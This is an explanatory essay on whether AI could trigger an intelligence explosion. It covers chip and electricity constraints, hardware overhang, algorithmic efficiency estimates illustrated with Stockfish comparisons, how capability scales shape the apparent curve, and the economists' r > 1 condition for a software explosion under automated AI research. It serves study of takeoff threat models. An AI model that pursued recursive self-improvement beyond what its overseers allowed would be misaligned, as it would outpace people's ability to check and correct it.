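Davidson and colleagues call their paper a rough research note, and its probabilities ignore regulation and other human obstacles. The three r values are also linked, so if extra computing power adds little intelligence, both chip loops are weaker than they look.

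### How fast computing power is growing now

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it was growing about sixfold a year. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

This is much faster than Moore's law, because companies are buying more chips as well as better ones. Epoch's price and sales data make it possible to separate the two effects for 2024 and 2025.

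| Growth over the year | Spending on AI chips, after inflation | Computing power per dollar | Computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 to end of 2024 | 2.5-fold | 1.44-fold | 3.6-fold |
| End of 2024 to end of 2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |

The second year's gain in computing power per dollar was unusually large because buyers were switching to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. From 2023 to 2025 the average gain was about 49% a year, which doubles what a dollar buys every 1.7 years. Computing power per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, so a trend based on a short period could show either stagnation or explosive growth.

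Hardly any of this growth is evidence for the chip loops, because people designed the chips with existing tools and built the factories. AI revenue does create a different feedback loop by paying for more chips, but it no longer covers the full cost. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that five large technology companies made $230 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Four of the five now invest more than their operations bring in. Spending can't outgrow income indefinitely, so growth in computing power will eventually depend more on better chips or cheaper production.

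The growth rate also depends on what counts as computing power. Epoch estimates that between mid-2025 and mid-2026, the peak 8-bit operations per second of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold, but their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the estimate, explains that an agent has to keep a long history of its task in memory, so memory and the connections between chips matter as much as arithmetic. By this measure, one GB300 has the capacity of eight H200s, the previous generation. When Epoch checked the measure against a real model, the GB300 reached only about half its calculated capacity. Epoch expects growth to slow, partly because the next generation should have only 2.2 times the GB300's capacity.

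### Factories and electricity

The world's AI computing capacity has risen about a thousandfold since 2022, helped by existing chip factories, an advantage that may not recur. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the industry was already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and its factories could switch to AI chips fairly easily. Once AI chips take up all of that capacity, further growth has to wait for new factories, which take years to build, and for the machines that go into them.

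Some of these shortages have already appeared. Epoch AI found that advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, limited production in late 2024. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limited it through 2025. An AI that designed a better processor overnight would not have relieved either shortage.

Electricity is another constraint. By late 2025 AI data centres were using about 29.6 gigawatts, as much as the state of New York at peak demand, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, which reports figures from Stanford University. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, cite Epoch's projection that the number of AI chips will grow tenfold by the end of 2028, from about 20 million in August 2026. Unless each chip uses less electricity, they would need at least ten times New York's peak demand. Chips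 are becoming more efficient, but not fast enough to offset the growth in computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their power requirements doubled every 13 months.

Delays like these change the recursive argument more than harder research does. Suppose the first doubling takes 18 months of research and then six months to manufacture and install the chips. The research time halves with each doubling, as Yudkowsky assumed, but the manufacturing and installation time stays fixed. Successive doublings then take 24 months, 15 months and 10.5 months, and eventually approach six months. After four years, when the original argument gives infinity, the computers have not quite completed their third doubling. After ten years, they have completed 14, a 16,000-fold increase, compared with 32-fold if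 every doubling took 24 months. Growth settles at fourfold a year, moderately faster than today's 2.5-fold. Robots might cut the six months to one, and growth would then settle at about 4,000-fold a year, still without an asymptote.

Physical limits would eventually end even that, but nobody has been good at predicting when. Eugene Leitl, answering Yudkowsky in 1996, thought that computers were "in the saturation zone already" and would soon reach the limits of the method for printing circuits on silicon. Yet Epoch estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the company's 2016 P100 chip. Solomonoff pointed out that computing had kept getting cheaper only because radically new technologies arrived in time, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see enough new technologies coming for several more orders of magnitude of improvement, but said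 that expecting more after that was a faith based on past performance.

### When the software arrives last

Computing power can also matter because it has accumulated while software lagged behind. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) discussed the argument, which they attributed to Solomonoff, Moravec and Vinge, that cheap hardware would soon lead to human-level AI. They doubted that the software would follow so readily. In a summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg noted that a billionfold increase in hardware since 1970 had not made machines correspondingly more intelligent. The missing ideas might be rare, and more researchers or faster computers might not help find them much sooner.

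However, slow progress in software can make the eventual change more abrupt. Suppose a laboratory can afford hardware for only one human-level AI. If the software is ready, the laboratory gets one artificial researcher and can add more only as fast as hardware gets cheaper. If the software takes another 20 years, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same budget runs about a thousand copies on the first day. The laboratory could instead run fewer copies at higher speed, an advantage Salamon (2011) also stressed. Writers on AI call this surplus a hardware overhang. Sandberg concluded that pessimists about software should expect a late but very sharp takeoff, and that it was hard to argue coherently for a late and smooth one.

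That conclusion assumes that the software won't need the extra hardware. In practice, the methods that worked use enormous amounts of computing power, so laboratories have not left their machines idle while waiting for an idea. To that extent, the world is closer to Sandberg's early, softer case.

But his early case is less soft than he thought, because training a modern AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. AI models process text in fragments called tokens, and each token takes about three times as much computation in training as in use. If a group of chips trains a model on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days, the same chips could in principle process 30 trillion over the next 100 days, or about 3.5 million a second. That is enough for 35,000 copies producing 100 tokens a second each. The real number would be lower, because memory limits how efficiently chips can run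 a model. Even so, the makers of the first AI able to do a researcher's job would probably have enough hardware to run thousands of copies, even if training it had taken every chip they could afford.

Demand for AI computing exceeds supply, so a laboratory that wanted to run thousands of artificial researchers would have to take chips from its paying customers or from training the next model.

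## Program efficiency and how it is measured

A laboratory that can't get more chips can still improve the programs it runs on the chips it has. Yudkowsky allowed for efficiency to be a curve that varies with computing power, but then argued as if it were a single quantity. The difference matters because a new program may be much better than an old one when both have plenty of computing power, but no better, or even worse, when both have little.

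### Old and new chess programs

Chess programs show this. Kominek compared Stockfish 17.1 (2025) with Stockfish 1.9.1 (2010) in *tests of stockfish1.9.1 against new stockfish with a single core*. He measured computing power by the number of positions a program examines before each move, and estimated how many the old version needs to match the new one. The middle row below is his projection for a match that Uri Blass proposed in the thread *new stockfish with 10n nodes per move against stockfish1.9.1*.

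| Positions per move, Stockfish 17.1 | Positions per move for Stockfish 1.9.1 to match it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| about 8,000 | 4 million | about 500 |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 1,000 |
| just under 33,000 | 256 million | about 8,000 |

When the new version examines four times as many positions, the old one needs about 64 times as many to match it. The savings in computing are somewhat smaller than these ratios, because newer versions do perhaps twice as much work on each position, but they are still large. By comparison, computers that doubled in speed every two years would have become about 180 times as fast between 2010 and 2025.

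Kominek measured the curves of five versions in another thread, *The future of computer chess*. Stockfish 1.31 never gains more than about 100 Elo points from examining twice as many positions, while Stockfish 16 gains up to 319, but only when it starts from very few positions. Kominek sees a ceiling near 4,000 points on his scale, because programs near that level make so few mistakes that most of their games are draws.

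A newer method can also be worse at small scales. Meloni (2021), in *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, compared hand-written rules with a small neural network for judging positions in Stockfish 13. When the program searched fewer than about 700 positions per move, the rules did as well as the network and sometimes better. In the largest searches, the network matched the rules' strength with a sixteenth as many positions. Stockfish searches positions about twice as fast with the rules, so the network needs roughly an eighth of the computing at large scales but about twice as much at small ones.

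Testing two programs at only one scale will miss all this. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) found that Stockfish 3 needs about 32 times as much computing as Stockfish 13 to play equally well. Over the eight years between the two versions, processors at a similar price became about eight times as fast, so software contributed more than hardware. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less and assumed that the figure would hold for longer ones. Kominek's results make that assumption doubtful. Hippke had already found signs of a changing ratio in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). Stockfish 8 could play at Kasparov's level on a desktop computer from 1994, but its advantage over older programs shrank on even slower machines.

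Software gains are also hard to separate completely from hardware gains. Czub argued that better machines run the same program faster, and that their extra memory and storage also let programmers use methods that would not have worked before. Some of the gain that appears to come from software is therefore a delayed result of better hardware.

### Building a model and running it

AI researchers usually measure efficiency by how much less computing a new method needs to reach the same result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines this saving as a function, f(C). If the old method uses C units of computing, the new one needs C ÷ f(C) for the same performance. For the two versions of Stockfish, f is about 500 when C is 4 million positions and about 8,000 when C is 256 million. Most published estimates give a single number, which assumes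 that f is the same at every scale.

In modern AI, training efficiency determines how much computing power a developer needs to build a model of a given ability, and running efficiency determines how much it needs to use the model afterwards. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 35,000 copies of an artificial researcher. If running efficiency doubles, the same chips can run 70,000 copies, each as capable as before. If training efficiency doubles, the laboratory can train its next model as though it had twice as many chips, so it gets a more capable researcher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares the effect of such savings to owning more hardware.

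Chan and colleagues use a single software level, A, for both running efficiency and training efficiency, and assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to A. This is nearly true by definition for running efficiency. They call the assumption "potentially questionable" for training efficiency, because it is unclear how many ordinary researchers a better researcher is worth, and even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. Yet existing estimates of the returns to research effort measure training efficiency, and nobody knows whether running efficiency would give similar returns.

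Improving one kind of efficiency can also worsen the other. For example, reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that switching to them was worth a tenfold increase in training computing, but these models cost much more to run.

### Estimates for language models

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises an influential 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues of pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. Using data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, they estimated that the computing needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. An earlier study of image recognition had found a similar halving time of nine months, with a wider interval of 4 to 25 months.

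Training budgets grew while methods improved, so it is hard to separate their effects on model performance in such estimates. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill (2025) argues that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two effects. They first combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability score for each model, and then used the equation

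capability = k × ln(training computing) + b.

Here k is how much extra computing helps, and b is how good the software is, including the training data. To estimate k, they needed models that differed in computing but not in software. They used three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models trained in the same way, and got an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year. Chan and colleagues get their figure of 4.5 months from this rate, which halves the computing needed in roughly that time.

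With this value of k, doubling training efficiency adds about 0.12 to a model's capability score. The gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is 0.56, so a jump of that size takes almost five doublings.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain because k is uncertain. A low k means that extra computing helps little, so the equation attributes more of the improvement to software. Using k from the first Llama family gives a fivefold yearly improvement, while the second family gives fourfold and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. With statistical error, the range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50 (the computing needed halves every two months). Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

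The cost of running models has fallen even faster by some measures. Chan and colleagues report that Cottier and colleagues (2025) found yearly price falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold, depending on the task and performance level. But cheaper chips account for part of these falls, and competition between sellers can also lower prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year for leading models. For open models alone, which any company can download and run, its estimate is about 3-fold a year after adjusting for falling hardware prices.

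A threefold yearly gain in running efficiency means that the computing power needed halves every seven and a half months, which is close to the 2024 estimate for training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the two estimates as agreeing and combines them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that the similar numbers have different causes, and that gains in running efficiency come mostly from distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. If that is right, the two rates can't simply be combined in a model of the loop, because distillation lets an existing ability run on less computing power but requires the larger model to be built first.

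Other estimates are much further apart. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts progress at about 1.6-fold a year when the training data and model size stay the same. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 60-fold a year, based on the least computing power anyone has used to reach each level of capability.

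| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly improvement | Halving time | Improvement over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | training, with data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold | 18 months | 4-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | training to a fixed performance at predicting text | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 20-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | running an open model, after hardware prices | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 27-fold |
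| Ho and colleagues | training to a fixed capability score | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 216-fold |
| MIRI | cheapest training run to reach a given level | 60-fold | 2 months | 216,000-fold |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. MIRI's figure measures how quickly the resources needed to match an existing model fall. Later developers can learn from earlier models, for instance by training on their outputs, but the developer of the most capable model can't do this to the same extent. The figure therefore helps estimate how soon other companies can catch up, but is of little use for estimating how fast the leader improves.

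Gundlach's low figure, on the other hand, leaves out better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in models with improvements in data. Their data ranged from a 2019 collection of web pages recommended by Reddit users to a 2025 collection that uses a trained program to pick the most useful text from the whole web. They say a naive reading of their result is that most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from the data. If so, an estimate that holds data fixed is too low for a self-improving AI, because the AI could choose and clean data itself.

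Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. Anyone who models the feedback loop starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months should therefore also try doubling times several times longer.

### Savings that grow with the budget

One of those assumptions is that an improvement saves the same proportion of computing at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models and changing one component at a time. Their baseline was an LSTM, a kind of network that reads text one token at a time and was common before 2017. Together, the improvements they tested cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap. Adding published estimates for changes they could not test,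 such as better data, brings the total to about 76. The 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold saving between 2012 and 2023.

To find out where the rest came from, they trained models of different sizes. The biggest change was the Transformer, which processes the tokens of a passage in parallel and underlies nearly all of today's language models. Its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating to typical 2023 budgets suggests that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduces the computing power needed about 350-fold. A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from reduces it another 3.7-fold, and the remaining improvements another 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,400-fold, which is much closer to 22,000 than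 76 is.

This extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Nobody knows how well a carefully tuned LSTM would do if trained with 2023 levels of computing power. The evidence that the gap between the two designs grows is stronger than the evidence for its size at that scale.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method researchers compare against. Suppose developers stop inventing anything and keep training the same kind of model, a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each token, while their budgets continue to grow about fourfold a year. Compared with an LSTM, the model's efficiency still rises by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage increases with scale. Compared with a standard Transformer, its advantage stays at about twofold, so its efficiency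 doesn't rise. Both figures are correct, but a laboratory could detect that its research had stalled only from the second.

A self-improving AI on a fixed stock of chips could run into this problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which better software raises capability only while the software level, A, is below the training computing power, T. Capability is T × A up to that point and T² beyond it. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing. In Yudkowsky's terms, the AI has reached a bottleneck that more intelligence can't remove unless it leads to more computing power.

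They also offer a more hopeful explanation for the same history. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scales because their budgets were growing and they were looking for such methods. With a fixed stock of chips, they might concentrate on getting more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. It isn't possible to tell from past data which explanation is right, since the leading companies' budgets have grown rapidly throughout. The data do suggest that efficiency estimates from this period are more likely to be too high than too low when applied to an AI with no new hardware.

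### How much room is left

For some tasks, mathematicians can prove a limit on how efficient any program could be. The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a recorded sound, into its frequencies. For a signal with n measurements, the obvious method takes about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n, and researchers long expected that to be close to the limit. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that it is the limit, apart from constant factors, for programs that only add numbers and multiply them by constants below some fixed size.

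Without that restriction on the constants, the limit is lower. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes very slightly fewer than n log n steps, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). On 24 November, the company proved exactly how fast the minimum number of steps grows with n in the standard linear-circuit model, where a program can still only add numbers and multiply them by constants, but the constants can be any size. According to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026), the minimum is about n times the square root of log n, and a computer has checked every step of the proof. The table uses base-2 logarithms and leaves out constant factors, which could make the new methods slower in practice.

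| Measurements, n | Obvious method, n² | Fast Fourier transform, n log n | Proved minimum, n√(log n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 3,200 |
| about 1 million | 1.1 trillion | 21 million | 4.7 million |

For a million measurements, the fast Fourier transform cut the number of steps about 50,000-fold, and the proved minimum is only about 4.5 times lower still. An expert who assumed that n log n was the limit even with constants of any size would have been wrong, but not by much compared with the progress already made. No amount of intelligence can beat the new minimum within that model, though a program might use an approximation or avoid the transform altogether.

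Nobody has a comparable proof for AI as a whole. Such a proof would need an exact definition of the task, and "solve problems as well as a good researcher" is too vague. Chan and colleagues accept that computational and physical limits must eventually slow progress, but say it is uncertain how much improvement is possible before then.

The differences between today's developers give a little evidence of how much program efficiency can improve. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the computing power they need to reach the same capability. The least efficient could therefore improve a great deal just by adopting what others already know, but this doesn't show how much further the most efficient could improve.

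## What the intelligence axis measures

Researchers can estimate program efficiency without saying how much more intelligent one model is than another, because they hold performance fixed. But to plot intelligence over time, they have to decide what the numbers measure, and that choice can change the curve's shape.

Chess ratings are a simple case. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, and a gap of 400 Elo points is a tenfold difference in strength. The best chess program's rating rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in 2020, an average of 47 points a year, so its strength grew 44-fold, or 31% a year. If progress was steady, it was both linear in Elo and exponential in strength.

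### Three scales in use

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 41 tests into one number for each model. Epoch AI works out how hard the tests are relative to one another from the models that have taken several of them. It can then compare an old model that took only easy tests with a new one that took only hard tests. Epoch AI gives the formula as

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

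where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%.

One point on the index therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed amount, which differs from test to test. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. On a mock version of an American mathematics competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% and GPT-5 scored 87%. The odds of a correct answer rose about 89-fold over those 20 points, or 25% per point, compounded. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80.

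According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (*The Epoch Brief*, 11 November), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The trend line gives 168 for that week, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174, so the record is at the top of the range expected from steady progress.

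The six-point gap between the record and the trend is only a weak hint of acceleration, because some of it may come from changes in the scale. Epoch fitted the trend to data from 1 September and recalculates every score when it adds new results. The previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra, had 166 points in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 169 by November.

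The research organisation METR uses a different scale, the time horizon, measured in hours of human work. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Horizons have grown exponentially or perhaps faster. When Epoch launched its index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. If that still holds, a rise of 14 points a year means horizons grow about sevenfold a year. However, METR's longest tasks take a person 16 hours, and METR says the current version of its test can't estimate horizons beyond that.

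The third scale is the computing-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing power developers would have needed to get the same improvement just by training a bigger model. Ho and colleagues estimate that the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was worth almost five doublings of training computing. That step is 12.4 points on the index, so a doubling is worth roughly 2.6 points. A rise of 14 points a year is then 5.4 doublings, or about 42-fold a year, from bigger training runs and better software together. This figure depends heavily on the value of a doubling, and if that were 3.5 points, the same rise would be only 16-fold.

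### One history, four shapes

The table follows a model that gains 14 index points a year. The last column applies the formula to an invented test with a difficulty of 150 and a = 0.2.

| Year | Index | Time horizon (start = 1) | Computing-equivalent (start = 1) | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 1 | 144 | 7 | 42 | 23% |
| 2 | 158 | 49 | 1,800 | 83% |
| 3 | 172 | 340 | 75,000 | 99% |

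The same progress is linear on the index, exponential in hours or computing-equivalents, and S-shaped on the test. It would be double exponential on a scale defined as e raised to the power of the computing-equivalent. The term "super-exponential" is therefore meaningful only for a specified scale.

The loop gain also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. On the index, each year's improvement is as large as the last, so the loop gain is 1. In computing-equivalents, the yearly improvements are 41, then about 1,700, then about 73,000, so the loop gain is 42. Yudkowsky's 1998 page gave no scale for intelligence, so his Transcend Point has no definite location.

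The "sharp snap upwards" could also be partly due to how people perceive intelligence. Sandberg describes a model in which machine intelligence grows at a constant rate, but people notice differences near the human level much more than differences far below it. Machines therefore seem to make no progress for years and then quickly surpass everyone.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress, from a straight line to a hyperbola with an asymptote, and tested how well each predicted later results. On the index, METR's horizon and a set of mathematics tests, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the line for earlier ones. Several curves that bend upwards also did well, so the data can't show which shape is right. The fits for METR's horizon used its logarithm,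 so a straight line there means exponential growth in hours, and an exponential curve would mean double-exponential growth.

The sudden change of slope is more robust, because a smooth change of scale can't remove a kink. But it may not apply to intelligence in general. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. The fourth measure, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

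### What survives a change of scale

Suppose capability follows y = 1/(1 − t), with t in years. The table shows it on the original scale and two others.

| Year | y | ln y | 1 − 1/y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.6 | 99% |

The first two curves have an asymptote at year 1. The third is a straight line that reaches 100% at year 1, so it doesn't look explosive. On all three scales, the AI still passes every attainable level (on the third, every level below 100%) before year 1, because relabelling the levels doesn't change when the AI passes them.

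The growth exponent is less robust to the choice of scale. It is 2 for y, 3 for the square root of y, and 1.5 for y squared. All three are above 1, so the asymptote remains, but a measured exponent of 1.5 is meaningful only for the scale on which it was measured.

Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does. His conditions for an asymptote then give the same answer for both, so choosing between a measure and its logarithm doesn't affect the result. When two measures aren't similar, an asymptote in one may be harmless. He compares this with Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, in which a quantity became infinite at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this was an artefact of the coordinates.

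METR's time horizon could have an asymptote of this kind. Suppose a model has the same chance of ruining a task in every hour of work. If it has a 90% chance of getting through each hour safely, its 50% horizon is 6.6 hours. At 99% the horizon is 69 hours, and at 99.9% it is about 690. As reliability approaches 100%, the horizon approaches infinity, but this only means that the model almost never makes mistakes on the kinds of task in the test. It might still be poor at learning from a few examples or having original ideas. Ord therefore thinks time horizons are probably the wrong tool for detecting an intelligence explosion.

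### Why test percentages can't show an explosion

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. However capable its successors are, they can add at most 2 percentage points to the first score and 0.1 to the second, so progress measured this way has to flatten even during an intelligence explosion.

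Percentages also measure progress poorly at the bottom of the range. GPT-4 scored 92% on a test of school arithmetic problems, which left little room to show later progress. It scored only 1% on the mock mathematics competition, which had therefore shown almost none of the progress made up to then. A jump like the one from 23% to 83% in the earlier table reflects the test's difficulty and need not mean that progress sped up. The index avoids the ceiling only as long as people keep writing harder tests.

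A model with a high score can also be unreliable. A score of 97% can mean that the model always fails the same 3% of questions, or that it has a 3% chance of failing any question on each try. In the second case, it would get a question right ten times in a row only 74% of the time. For a self-improving AI, reliability may matter more than the best single result, because an unnoticed mistake early in a long research project can spoil all the later work.

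### Faster thinking, more copies and better thinking

If new software let a laboratory run its artificial researchers on a thousandth of the computing power, the laboratory could run a thousand times as many copies. To the extent that the hardware allows, it could instead run each copy a thousand times as fast, which would fit a year of thinking into less than nine hours. Neither change would make any of the researchers better at research.

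In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguished an explosion in speed from one in intelligence. He considered a society of minds living inside a computer. If the computer gets faster and speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside would see a burst of activity, but the inhabitants could solve only the problems they would have solved anyway, given more time.

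How much this matters depends on whether extra time can replace ability. In chess it can to a surprising extent. Kominek's estimates imply that a 2010 version of Stockfish can match the 2025 version if it examines about 8,000 times as many positions. This may be less true in science, where Chan and colleagues warned that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. Copies are also less useful than speed when each step depends on the one before.

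Ord argues that recent economic models mostly describe a labour explosion. They track the software level, A, which measures efficiency. If A rises a millionfold, the same chips produce a million times as much work by researchers of the original ability. Tracking efficiency avoids the problem of measuring intelligence but leaves the intelligence explosion unmodelled.

He considers such a model roughly a lower bound, since an AI that could make itself more efficient could also work on becoming more intelligent, and would presumably do both. That is a reasonable view of which research an AI would choose, but the numbers in these models may still overstate how much a million extra researchers would achieve.

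### Is there one thing to measure?

The curves assume that intelligence can be put on a single axis. Ord says that researchers don't agree on what intelligence is, and cites François Chollet, who argues that it is the ability to learn many skills efficiently. By that definition, a model that scores well only because it trained on an enormous amount of data isn't very intelligent.

Models can also rank differently on different skills. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A high index score does not guarantee useful work either. Hong gave six models, including the two with the highest index scores, real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

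The feedback loop seems to need only skill at AI research, not general intelligence. An AI that excelled at AI research could improve its successor even if it were bad at poetry or diplomacy. That leaves less to measure, but AI research is itself a mixture of skills, from writing code to judging which results to believe, and AIs have shown uneven abilities when tested on such work. Requiring only research skill also weakens the conclusion, because an explosion in that skill wouldn't necessarily produce an AI that surpasses people at everything. Ord notes that even unlimited computing might leave an AI weak wherever there is no clear way to score its answers.

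For modelling the loop, measuring how much AI speeds up research may be more useful than measuring intelligence. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was making Anthropic's AI research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. This speedup is hard to estimate, but it doesn't depend on a scale of intelligence, because it compares how long the same progress takes with and without AI. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring the progress that people would have made in a decade without it, whether that progress was linear or exponential.

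## Better software on fixed hardware: do the returns outrun the difficulty?

An AI company that automated its research could use each improvement in software to run more artificial researchers on the same chips, and those researchers could improve the software further. If progress kept accelerating this way without new hardware, it would be a software intelligence explosion. That depends on whether the number of researchers grows faster than the work gets harder.

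*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) illustrates this with a toy model. A fixed stock of chips runs one artificial researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers and three months, the third takes 18 papers and four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the second takes a month and a half, the third takes just over a month, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. The dividing line is a factor of two, because each doubling in efficiency also doubles the number of researchers.

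### Where the condition comes from

Economists reach the same result with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. If A is the software level and L is the amount of research labour, then

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

The first constant, δ, is the productivity of each researcher, and it sets the overall pace.

The second, λ, measures how much extra researchers help. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Economists usually assume λ is lower, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 52% faster.

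The third, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.4, the growth rate that a team of fixed size can achieve falls by 24% each time the software level doubles.

When people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers. Growth in A therefore slows down unless somebody keeps hiring. If AI does all the research, labour depends on the software:

L = C × A,

where C is the fixed computing power. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers. Putting this into the first equation gives

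dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β),

and dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). As A increases, this rate rises only if λ is greater than β. The usual way to write the condition is r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth keeps slowing but never stops.

The letter r is confusing because it has two meanings. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses it for the growth exponent, 1 + λ − β. His r and the economists' r always fall on the same side of 1, so either one shows whether growth accelerates, but their values otherwise differ.

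### The same r at different speeds

In the next table, the first doubling of software takes 4.5 months, the recent pace that Chan and colleagues use.

| λ | β | r = λ/β | Growth exponent | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.9 months | 1.3 months | after 35 months |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 4.2 months | 2.4 months | after 67 months |
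| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | none |
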